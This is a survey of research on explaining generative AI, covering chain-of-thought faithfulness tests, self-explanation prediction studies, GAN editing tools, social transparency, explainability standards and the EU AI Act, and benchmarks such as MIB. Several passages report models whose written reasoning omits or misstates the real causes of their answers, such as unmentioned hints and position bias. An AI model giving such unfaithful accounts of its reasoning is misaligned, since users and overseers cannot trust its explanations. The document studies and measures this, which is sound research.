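Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested chains of thought by changing them. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In other tests, they replaced the chain with dots or had another model reword it. They mainly tested an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters, which is long out of date. The table gives results for four of their eight tasks. The sensitivity scores are zero if the answer never changes and higher the more often it changes.

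| Task | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Writing a chain of thought changed over 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on ARC Easy. On LogiQA it changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model can rely on a chain that does not help it. A string of dots in place of the chain did not raise accuracy, which suggests the benefit does not come merely from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Rewording the chain also made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit probably did not depend on information hidden in the choice of words.

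The researchers also gave models of several sizes sums of 2 to 16 numbers. The same model relied more on its chain for longer sums, and larger models relied on it less for a given sum. This supports the view that a model needs a chain to compute the answer when a task is too hard to do in one step. In one sum of eight numbers, the model wrote the partial sums 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then the total, 492. If someone changed 140 to 150, a model that relied on its written steps should answer 502, while a model that had already worked out the total would still answer 492.

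However, a chain can be faithful even if the model does not rely on it. A model that can do an easy sum internally may still write down the steps it used, making the chain accurate but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and treat their tests as ways to rule out particular failures rather than as proof that a chain is faithful.

### What an unmentioned cause shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text could list everything that influenced an answer, so a missing hint may be an omission from an otherwise accurate account. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. But replacing those chains with dots often changed the answer (in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint type), so the models were using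 chains that did not mention the hint.

To measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain, they compared the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer under different combinations of question and chain:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x_h$ are the questions without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains the model wrote for them. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with $x$ and $c$. Replacing only $x$ with $x_h$ raises it to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Replacing only $c$ with $c_h$ raises it from 0.10 to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.50. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks.

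This shows that the chains affected the answers, but not that they gave the real reasons for them. A chain that supports option B will make B more likely even if the model generated the argument only to fit the hint. The indirect effect measures how the chain changes the answer and doesn't show why the model wrote that chain.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains, the rate for Gemma-3-4B approached 90% for the professor's hint, which they take as evidence of omission. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it with probability $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$. The result is therefore just as compatible with a model that rarely discloses the hint, and a user normally sees only one chain. The judge that detected mentions was also unreliable.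 In a check against human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and sampling 16 chains gives it more chances to report a false one.

An omission can mislead as badly as a false statement. Someone who accepts the model's argument for B will expect the same answer without the professor's hint, and that expectation will be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found examples of both failures in Qwen3-8B's chains without planting any hints:

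- **A wrong reason.** The model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining in its chain that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.
- **An omitted reason.** A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and most of its chains did not discuss how to portray him. With a fictional name in place of Wilson's, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30.

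A newer approach compares the chain of thought with the network's internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the model's internal states into words, layer by layer, for each token of the chain. The researchers then train a classifier on these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning, and report that the classifier works across datasets and architectures. The disagreement over which chains to label unfaithful presumably affects such classifiers too.

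### Predicting the model's other answers

Another test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a version for language models called counterfactual simulatability. It scores an explanation on how often readers' predictions are right and on how wide a range of new inputs the explanation lets them make predictions for. A well-informed reader may predict well without an explanation, so later studies also measure accuracy without one.

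Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five smaller models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. For most of the questions, the similar case was a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. If $a$ is the share of correct predictions, the normalised gain is

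$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

An improvement from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, depending on the model. By topic, it ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on predictions of diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar two-phase design, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

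Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 8% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of taking no active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations worked better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a difference Mayne and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied. Even the small remaining advantage need not come from access to the computation that produced the answer, since a model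 that consistently gives more weight to certain symptoms would do so in both its answers and its explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues extended the test to open-ended text and got a less favourable result. They had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. With 30 responses to each version, chance is unlikely to explain such a difference. Predictors then had to distinguish edits that changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points from edits that changed it by at most 15.

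Explanations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the two models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same data about Qwen's behaviour. Llama then predicted Qwen's behaviour at least as well as Qwen did.

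The positive results of Mayne and colleagues come from a generative model used as a classifier. Their questions listed a few features, so an explanation could cover much of what mattered by naming the right ones. In open-ended text, the cause could be anything in the prompt, including a parameter's name. But the contrast does not prove that self-explanations fail for generated text in general, because Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour, which may be especially hard for a model to explain. A fairer comparison would use the same models on ordinary generated text, for example to predict whether a summary would still mention the lift after a given edit.

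### Written reasons and attribution scores

A written explanation can state a rule, such as that chest pain matters only in patients over 50, or an intention, such as keeping a summary short. A list of attribution scores can express neither, because it gives chest pain a single number and has no place for intentions. However, Shapley values must satisfy axioms, so an analyst can check whether they add up to the right total. Written explanations have no such axioms, and therefore no guarantee that could hold or fail when the model changes.

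Researchers can use the same prediction test for attribution scores and for explanations that models write themselves. Mayne and colleagues point out that LIME already aims to predict a model's outputs accurately for inputs near the one being explained. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* turns attribution scores into sentences and compares them with models' own written reasons. A predictor sees a passage, a question and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a new question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. Methods that read a model's internals can also fail such tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors access to three of these methods, including sparse autoencoders, and none led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone.

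A user can often check a written reason by editing the part of the input it refers to. Suppose a model summarises a hotel review, and its stated reason for mentioning the lift is that the review complained about it twice. The user can delete one complaint and see whether the new summary still mentions the lift. A stated intention, such as helping guests with heavy luggage, is harder to check because no edit to the review would remove it. The user could instead add to the prompt that all the readers travel light, and see whether the lift disappears from the summary.

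## Methods built for one application, and what standards ask of them

Researchers can apply attribution scores, counterfactuals and written reasons to many kinds of model, but other explanation methods work with only one kind of generator, task or interface. *Explainable Generative AI*, the review from the University of Jyväskylä, calls these methods "application-bound" and takes them as a sign that the field has no common standards.

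### How many methods are specific to generative AI

The review, published in January 2026, covers 18 earlier reviews and 45 empirical studies selected from 261 database records. In the empirical studies, the reviewers counted 43 explanation techniques usable on AI in general and 28 specific to generative AI. They report that none of the 28 works across all of generative AI.

The article prints these counts as 53.3% and 46.7%, but 43 and 28 are 60.6% and 39.4% of the 71 techniques. The printed percentages would fit 32 and 28 techniques out of 60, so the 43 may be a misprint. They would also fit 24 and 21 of the 45 studies. The chart's caption supports this second reading, since it describes a distribution of articles and labels the numbers in brackets as quantities of techniques. If so, both counts are correct, and 46.7% is the share of studies that used techniques specific to generative AI.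 The article also has two totals that are off by one. Excluding 86 of 150 articles leaves 64, not 63, and the yearly counts of empirical studies add up to 44, not 45.

The meaning of "usable" is a bigger problem. Several of the 45 studies explain classifiers. Bird and Lotfi, for example, applied Grad-CAM to a model that separates real photographs from generated ones, and Pontorno and colleagues used LIME in deepfake detection. Both methods work there for the same reasons as on any other classifier. Where a study does explain a generator, the count shows at most that someone could run the technique, which is the first of the three tests of transfer. It does not show that the explanations were faithful.

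The reviewers' search also shaped the sample. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of peer-reviewed work in English for both a phrase such as "explainable AI" and a phrase such as "generative AI". A paper on attribution in diffusion models may contain neither phrase. DAAM, TRAK, AttnLRP and the work on sparse autoencoders are absent from the 45 studies, so the counts describe research labelled as explainable generative AI better than they describe the available methods.

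It is also not very surprising that none of the 28 techniques is universal. A method that runs on both language models and image generators can use only what the two have in common, such as gradients, activations or a training loss. Classifiers have these as well, so the method would count as usable on AI in general. The remaining techniques are therefore narrow almost by definition. One possible exception is holding the sampling noise fixed while changing the input, which makes sense for language models and diffusion models but not for a deterministic classifier.

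### Concept Lens

A GAN such as StyleGAN2 generates each picture from a random vector, called the picture's code. Adding a fixed direction to the code changes the picture, and some directions make recognisable edits, such as closing a cat's eyes. Algorithms can find hundreds of directions but don't name them, and a direction that closes one cat's eyes may do something else to another cat. *Concept Lens* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for finding out which edits work on which pictures.

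For most of their experiments they drew 400 random codes and computed 400 directions from the generator's weights with an existing algorithm, SeFA. Combining every code $w$ with every direction $d$ gives 160,000 edited pictures $G(w+\alpha d)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Nobody can look through that many, so the tool arranges the codes and the directions in two trees and shows the pictures for whichever branches the user selects. Two directions are close together in their tree if they have similar effects on the same codes:

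$$D(d_j,d_k)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|f(w_n+\alpha d_j)-f(w_n+\alpha d_k)\big\|$$

Here $f$ is a numerical description of the generated picture, which a separate vision model computes.

The tool also measures how far each edit moves a picture from the original, $\|f(w)-f(w+\alpha d)\|$. For a group of pictures, the mean of these distances is the edit's magnitude and their standard deviation is its variability. Suppose one direction moves four cat pictures by 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another moves them by 1.6, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2. Both have a magnitude of 0.85, but the variability is 0.05 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Large, consistent edits appear in blue, and large but variable ones in purple.

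One direction closed the eyes of most cats but not of kittens. Jeong and colleagues noticed that kittens in their dataset usually have their eyes open, which may be why the generator never learned the edit for them. In another group of cats, closed eyes came with an open mouth, and the researchers suspect a bias in the pictures of orange-and-white Maine Coons. They did not test either explanation by retraining the generator on different pictures. The tool can also rebuild the tree of directions for a chosen group. For women with glasses, this brought together edits that removed the glasses and left the face mostly unchanged, which had been scattered in the tree for all faces.

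The variability measure, which Jeong and colleagues call a proxy for semantic consistency, compares only the sizes of the changes, not their kinds. If a direction closes one cat's eyes and opens another cat's mouth, and both changes have size 0.85, the variability is zero. Comparing the vectors $f(w+\alpha d)-f(w)$, not just their lengths, would detect the difference.

A deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of the input first, is undefined for Concept Lens. The tool doesn't score the individual numbers in a code, and those numbers have no obvious "absent" value. It also has no explanation target, because it describes what a direction does to a group of pictures, not why one picture came out as it did. An analyst could adapt the test by ranking directions by how much they change a picture and then removing each one from the code. But the size of the change would then be used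 both to rank the directions and to measure success, so a good result would be partly due to the test's design.

Concept Lens claims that the direction closes the eyes of adult cats but not of kittens. To test this, a researcher could generate a few hundred new images of adult cats and kittens, apply the edit, and have people who do not know the prediction record whether the eyes closed.

On the paper's conference page, Jeong and colleagues describe Concept Lens as a tool for "any generative models", but they tested it only on StyleGAN2 and left diffusion models and a user evaluation to future work. It is limited to GANs mainly because its developers have not yet tried it on other models. The tool needs only original and edited outputs, so it may apply more widely than the label "application-bound" implies. For a language model, prompts could replace the codes, steering directions could replace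 the edits, and $f$ could be a text embedding. The analyst would have to hold the sampling noise fixed, or chance differences between texts would count as variability.

### Social transparency

Most explanation methods would give an engineer who is deciding whether to use a code generator's Java-to-Python translation some information about the model, whereas social transparency would show her what other people did with the model's output. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, describe social transparency as annotating an AI system's output with who did what, when and why. In their example, a salesperson gets a suggested price along with the main factors behind it, such as costs and the prices other clients pay. If a colleague had rejected a similar suggestion because the client was about to leave, a note saying so would add information that the model's own explanation could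 not contain. Ehsan and Riedl report that, in a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, such annotations helped users calibrate their trust in the system.

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, applied the idea to code generators. They held nine online workshops with 43 people from a large technology company, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers. Each workshop covered one of three tasks: translating code, completing code or writing code from a description. Participants saw real output from the models of the time and imagined themselves as Alex, a fictional engineer.

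To explore social transparency, the researchers showed a picture of Alex among his teammates and asked what he might want to know about their use of the AI. They collected 111 responses and sorted them by stage of a software project:

- At the start, participants wanted to know who on the team would use the AI, and for what.
- When designing a program, they wanted to hear about errors and pitfalls that colleagues had met.
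- While writing it, they wanted to see similar requests and to know whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code.
- During testing, they asked how others had checked the output and whether the AI had made the team faster.
- After release, they asked how colleagues had adjusted the model and how the team could feed its corrections back into it.

These responses describe what people wanted from the feature, but nobody used a working version of it, so the study cannot show that it leads to better decisions. Sun and colleagues chose imagined scenarios because most software engineers had no experience with code generators at the time, and engineers who use them every day might ask for different things.

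Social transparency predates its use in generative AI and also applies to other kinds of AI, although the Jyväskylä reviewers list it as one of five novel techniques for generative AI. Sun and colleagues state that they adapted their designs from methods for discriminative AI, and according to Ehsan and Riedl, people can attach the annotations to any AI recommendation or decision.

A deletion test makes even less sense here than for Concept Lens because the colleague's note was never part of the model's input. Removing the note from the screen does not change the generated code, so the test would give every note a score of zero, including one that stops the engineer from using a faulty function. The test would be meaningful only if the tool also fed the notes to the model, and then it would measure their effect on the model, not on the engineer.

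Social transparency therefore has no faithfulness to test, though a note can be inaccurate about what the colleague did or why. An experiment could also measure whether the notes serve their purpose. Engineers could review the same set of generated functions, some of them faulty, with notes for half of the engineers and none for the rest. The researchers would count the faulty functions each group accepted and the sound ones it rejected, since notes that made people reject everything would not help.

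Sun and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as whatever helps people understand an AI system well enough to reach their goals. This avoids the objection that social transparency, as a record of other people's behaviour, does not explain the model at all. But the definition also covers the model's documentation, so a well-written manual could outrank every method that examines the model. A narrower definition, limited to what explains the model itself, is therefore better for comparing methods. This is a reason to assess social transparency separately rather than give it a low score.

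### Four reasons why one standard fits poorly

Methods like these differ in the questions they are used to answer, the people they are meant for, the outputs they deal with and how they succeed. Not all of these differences prevent a common standard.

In the first half of the same workshops, participants wrote down questions that Alex would want answered. Sun and colleagues sorted these into 11 categories. The largest, with about 16% of the questions, was about the input, such as how specific a request has to be. The next largest were about what the AI can produce, how it works in general, how well it performs and how to get better results. "Why" questions, which attribution methods try to answer, ranked seventh, and "what if" questions, the subject of counterfactual explanations, ranked last.

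Attribution can still matter despite this order, because participants usually asked "why" questions after a surprising or suspicious output, and people new to a tool have seen few of those. But a benchmark made up only of attribution tests would miss most of what these participants asked. Questions about discriminative AI vary too. Seven of the 11 categories already appeared in a list that Liao and colleagues had compiled for it, and the additions were input, control, limitations, and system requirements and impact. A standard can handle this variety by requiring developers to state which question an explanation answers, but it cannot put "Why did it write this line?" and "Which languages does it accept?" on one scale.

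The audience is less of an obstacle. In the Jyväskylä review, developers and end users are the most common audiences, while policymakers and educators get little attention. Schneider adds that generative AI makes users and developers harder to distinguish, because people without programming skills can now build applications on top of a language model. Generative AI's users also include schoolchildren and older people with little technical knowledge. These groups need different explanations, but researchers can give them the same kind of task. Schneider cites a 2023 comparison by Silva and colleagues of how several types of explanation affected people's interaction with an AI agent. Counterfactuals did best and bare probability scores worst, with a difference of only 20%. Researchers can evidently compare such different explanations on the same task, and the small difference is a good reason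 to do so before building an elaborate method.

The type of output matters more for judging the output itself than for judging its explanation. An engineer can run generated code to check the result, but nobody can check a painting that way. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study also distinguished between the code's correctness, running time, memory use, readability and ease of testing. A warning that the model is "uncertain" about a line is therefore ambiguous, since the line could be correct but slow, and some participants asked which aspect the warning referred to. Naming the explanation target removes this ambiguity. It also allows the same test to work for very different outputs, as the linear datamodelling score does for class labels, texts and pictures.

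The criteria for success are the hardest to reconcile. Among the 45 studies, Bryan-Kinns and colleagues linked the internal dimensions of a music generator to musical attributes so that a composer can control them. Sachan and colleagues kept a tamper-resistant record of how banking lawyers use generated text so that an auditor can check it later. El-Zanfaly and colleagues let people get to know a generator by shaping sand. A composer's control and an auditor's record have no common unit, so any weighted average of the two would reflect the values of whoever chose the weights. A standard could still require separate results for each purpose and the same test for all methods that share a purpose.

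### Habits that make results hard to compare

Much of the remaining difficulty in comparing methods comes from how researchers report their work. The table counts the studies that the Jyväskylä reviewers cite under five kinds of evaluation. A study can appear in several rows, even the last, if it tested one technique but not another.

| Evaluation | Studies cited |
|---|---|
| Metrics of the model's performance, such as accuracy | 14 |
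| Metrics aimed at the explanation or its effect on users | 11 |
| Informal observation, such as inspecting examples | 14 |
| Judgement by experts | 9 |
| At least one technique without any evaluation | 13 |

Formal surveys of users were rare. The 14 studies in the first row may have measured their models' accuracy well, but accuracy does not measure the quality of an explanation. If a fake-image detector's accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, its heat maps may be as unfaithful as before. A faithful explanation of a poor model will show poor reasoning, so it can be mistaken for a bad explanation.

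Even the count of 11 studies in the second row is generous. The reviewers include Concept Lens there because it reports edit magnitude and variability, but these numbers describe what the generator does when someone moves a code. They are the content of the explanation, not a measure of its quality. Jeong and colleagues present example cases and leave user testing for later.

Many studies report that explanations increased users' trust or satisfaction. The reviewers could not combine these results because the studies used different scales and procedures. Even with a common scale, a rise in trust would not be enough to show an improvement, because fluent but unfaithful explanations also raise trust. It counts as an improvement only if people trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

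Researchers studying generative models don't have to measure accuracy instead of explanation quality, rely on a few examples or skip evaluation. A standard could rule out these practices without specifying how to compare a heat map with a colleague's note.

### Official standards

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NISTIR 8312. Under these principles, an AI system should

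- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- provide explanations that the intended audience can understand;
- provide explanations that correctly reflect how it reached the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when sufficiently confident in its output.

The first principle requires only that a system give an explanation, so even a bad one can satisfy it. The second concerns the audience, and the third is close to faithfulness. The principles are voluntary and set no numerical thresholds. They apply to outputs in general, including generated text and images, but the last one fits a general-purpose generator badly. A classifier of bird species can decline to label an apple, whereas a chatbot's developers may have intended it for almost any request. The log probability of a text is also not a ready substitute for confidence, because a true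 statement in unusual words can be less probable than a common falsehood.

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification, covers explainability throughout an AI system's life cycle. Its scope includes the behaviour, outputs and results of machine learning systems, which is broad enough to include generative models. It describes approaches and methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives and helps organisations choose which to use for each objective. However, a vendor could not cite it as proof that an explanation meets a minimum level of faithfulness.

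The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) guide 2894-2024 describes an architectural framework for explainable AI, covering types of technique, their uses and their evaluation. IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to setting a measurable threshold. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators, and its intended scope includes chatbots. For users, one level requires the system to explain on request what it has just done, and a higher one requires it to say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. An assessor can check whether a system offers these explanations, but the levels do not measure whether the explanations are faithful. A language model could offer both kinds by writing plausible accounts of itself, and the tests of self-explanations show that such accounts are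 sometimes wrong.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to filter job applications. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to supply information that helps explain its output. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently transparent", so Article 13 mainly sets duties of design and documentation.

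These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.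 But it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

Both articles depend on how an organisation uses a system, not on whether the system is discriminative or generative. A language model's summary of a hotel review falls outside them, but its text can fall within them if a recruiter uses the model to summarise and compare job applications. The Act's specific rules for generated content, in Article 50, require providers to mark it as artificial but not to explain why the model produced it.

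Under Article 86, an employer might usefully explain to a rejected applicant that the recruiter read only the model's summary, which left out two years of relevant work. Attribution scores could help the employer find out why the model omitted those years, but not whether the recruiter had also opened the original application. For that, the employer would need a record of who did what, when and why, which social transparency provides.

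## What existing benchmarks of explanation quality measure

None of the official standards sets a threshold for faithfulness, so comparisons between explanation methods depend on benchmarks that researchers build themselves. For classifiers, a common starting point is Quantus, an open-source toolkit that Hedström and colleagues released in 2022. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for attention-based models, Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups. Besides faithfulness and localisation, they cover

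- robustness, or whether small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same;
- complexity, or how few features the explanation uses;
- randomisation, or whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are random;
- axiomatic metrics, which check properties such as completeness.

Quantus comes with no fixed models, reference explanations or ranking, so two studies can use it and reach opposite conclusions. Nishankar and colleagues, who used Quantus to compare image classifiers, attribute such conflicts to differences in datasets, masking thresholds and the values that replace removed pixels.

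### Deletion and insertion tests

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a blank text a score of 0.1. The score rises by 0.6 if the text contains "spotless", "immaculate" or both, and by another 0.2 if it contains "kind". The word "Tuesday" has no effect, so a text with all four words scores 0.9. The table compares three explanations that each rank the words by importance. For each ranking, it lists the scores as a researcher deletes the words in that order, or adds them to a blank text in the same order, and the area under each score curve.

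| Ranking | Deleting | Area | Inserting | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotless, immaculate, kind, Tuesday | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| spotless, kind, immaculate, Tuesday | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Tuesday, kind, immaculate, spotless | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45 |

A good ranking has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. The ranking that starts with "Tuesday" comes last on both tests, but a different ranking comes first on each. Neither result is wrong in this example, because the tests measure different things. The ranking with the two synonyms together at the top does best on deletion, because the score falls sharply only when both are gone. The ranking with "kind" in second place does best on insertion, because a second synonym adds nothing to the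 score.

A more serious problem is that a text with most of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words did not matter. Photographs with grey squares over them have the same problem. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, a benchmark that also removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrains the classifier. The altered images then resemble the training data, but the retrained classifier is not the one the explanations described. Another option is to fill the gaps with plausible content, but the result then depends on the content chosen. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how such choices affect the metrics.

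### Benchmarks with a known answer

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided strange inputs in *FunnyBirds* by designing the training data themselves. Their dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can render any bird again without its beak. The classifier has already seen such birds, because the training set includes pictures with missing parts. For those pictures, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as equally correct.

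Hesse and colleagues' benchmark removes parts of a bird and uses the resulting fall in the class score as the ground truth for each part's importance. It adds up a heat map's scores within each part and checks whether the totals correlate with these falls. It also checks whether an explanation covers enough parts to identify the species. If the beak and tail are enough to identify it and the explanation highlights the beak and wings, the explanation scores one half. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method, including methods that do not produce heat maps. They warn that translating different types of explanation into part scores is never entirely fair. Their ground truth also treats each part separately, so it can miss effects that depend on several parts together.

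*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of explanation methods for classifiers of tabular data. It compares six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on neural networks and logistic regression models. The models were trained on seven real datasets, on subjects such as credit and heart disease, and one synthetic dataset. Eleven metrics cover the explanations' faithfulness, stability and fairness. Fairness here means that explanations are equally good for majority and minority groups.

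The synthetic dataset addresses a flaw in earlier benchmarks of this kind. If the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a classifier may use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then count as wrong, because the known answer describes the data and not the model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore made all the features independent and placed the data points in well-separated clusters. For each cluster, they chose at random which features affect the label and how strongly. They prove that any accurate model must then rely on the intended features. The proof does not apply to realistic text, where words depend heavily on each other.

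Researchers can still give a generator's outputs known correct explanations by other means. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces CATT, a benchmark for training-data attribution that fine-tunes language models on invented facts. The models can only have learned these facts from the fine-tuning documents, so the researchers know which documents an attribution method should find. Combining only a document's highest token scores added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found. However, CATT tests facts learned in fine-tuning, and a fact that a model learned from thousands of web pages during pretraining has no such clear source.

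*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* calls evaluating attributions for ordinary generated text "inherently ill-posed" because there is no ground truth. As a substitute for ground truth, it matched the wording of generated biographies to the table of facts in the prompt. As with OLMoTrace, a match does not show that the model used the matching text.

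### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour through its internal components. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods from this field on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The models complete sentences with the right name, do arithmetic and answer multiple-choice questions about colours and school science.

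One track of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to be responsible for a behaviour. To test one, the software leaves the circuit alone and overwrites everything else with activations from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

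where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. $\mathcal N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything overwritten. If $m$ is 4 for the full network, −4 for the overwritten one and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is $6/8=0.75$. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach $m=6$ and a faithfulness of 1.25.

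Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined two scores. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so a faithfulness of 1.25 counts as better than 0.75. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so those two values count as equally wrong. The distance suits explanation better because a circuit that outperforms the model does not describe it accurately.

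The next table gives this distance on three tasks (lower is better). The last column gives the probability that a method scores a connection inside a known circuit above one outside it (higher is better). This probability comes from a small model that the researchers trained to contain that circuit.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
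| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Overwriting each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of that effect | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients, on inputs | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| The same with integrated gradients, on activations | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients on inputs performed best on average over all the tasks and both scores. The last column, however, doesn't match the others well. Overwriting each connection in turn produced the circuits that behaved most like GPT-2, but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without changing anything in the network, scored poorly on the distance measure but found the known circuit as well as integrated gradients on inputs did. This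 comparison covers only one small model, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that running the slow overwriting method on fewer examples hurt its results. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a circuit contains the connections the model uses just because it behaves like the model.

The other track evaluates methods for finding variables inside a network. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The researcher can test this by taking whatever part of the network seems to store the carry and replacing its value with the value from $30+47$, where the carry is zero. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

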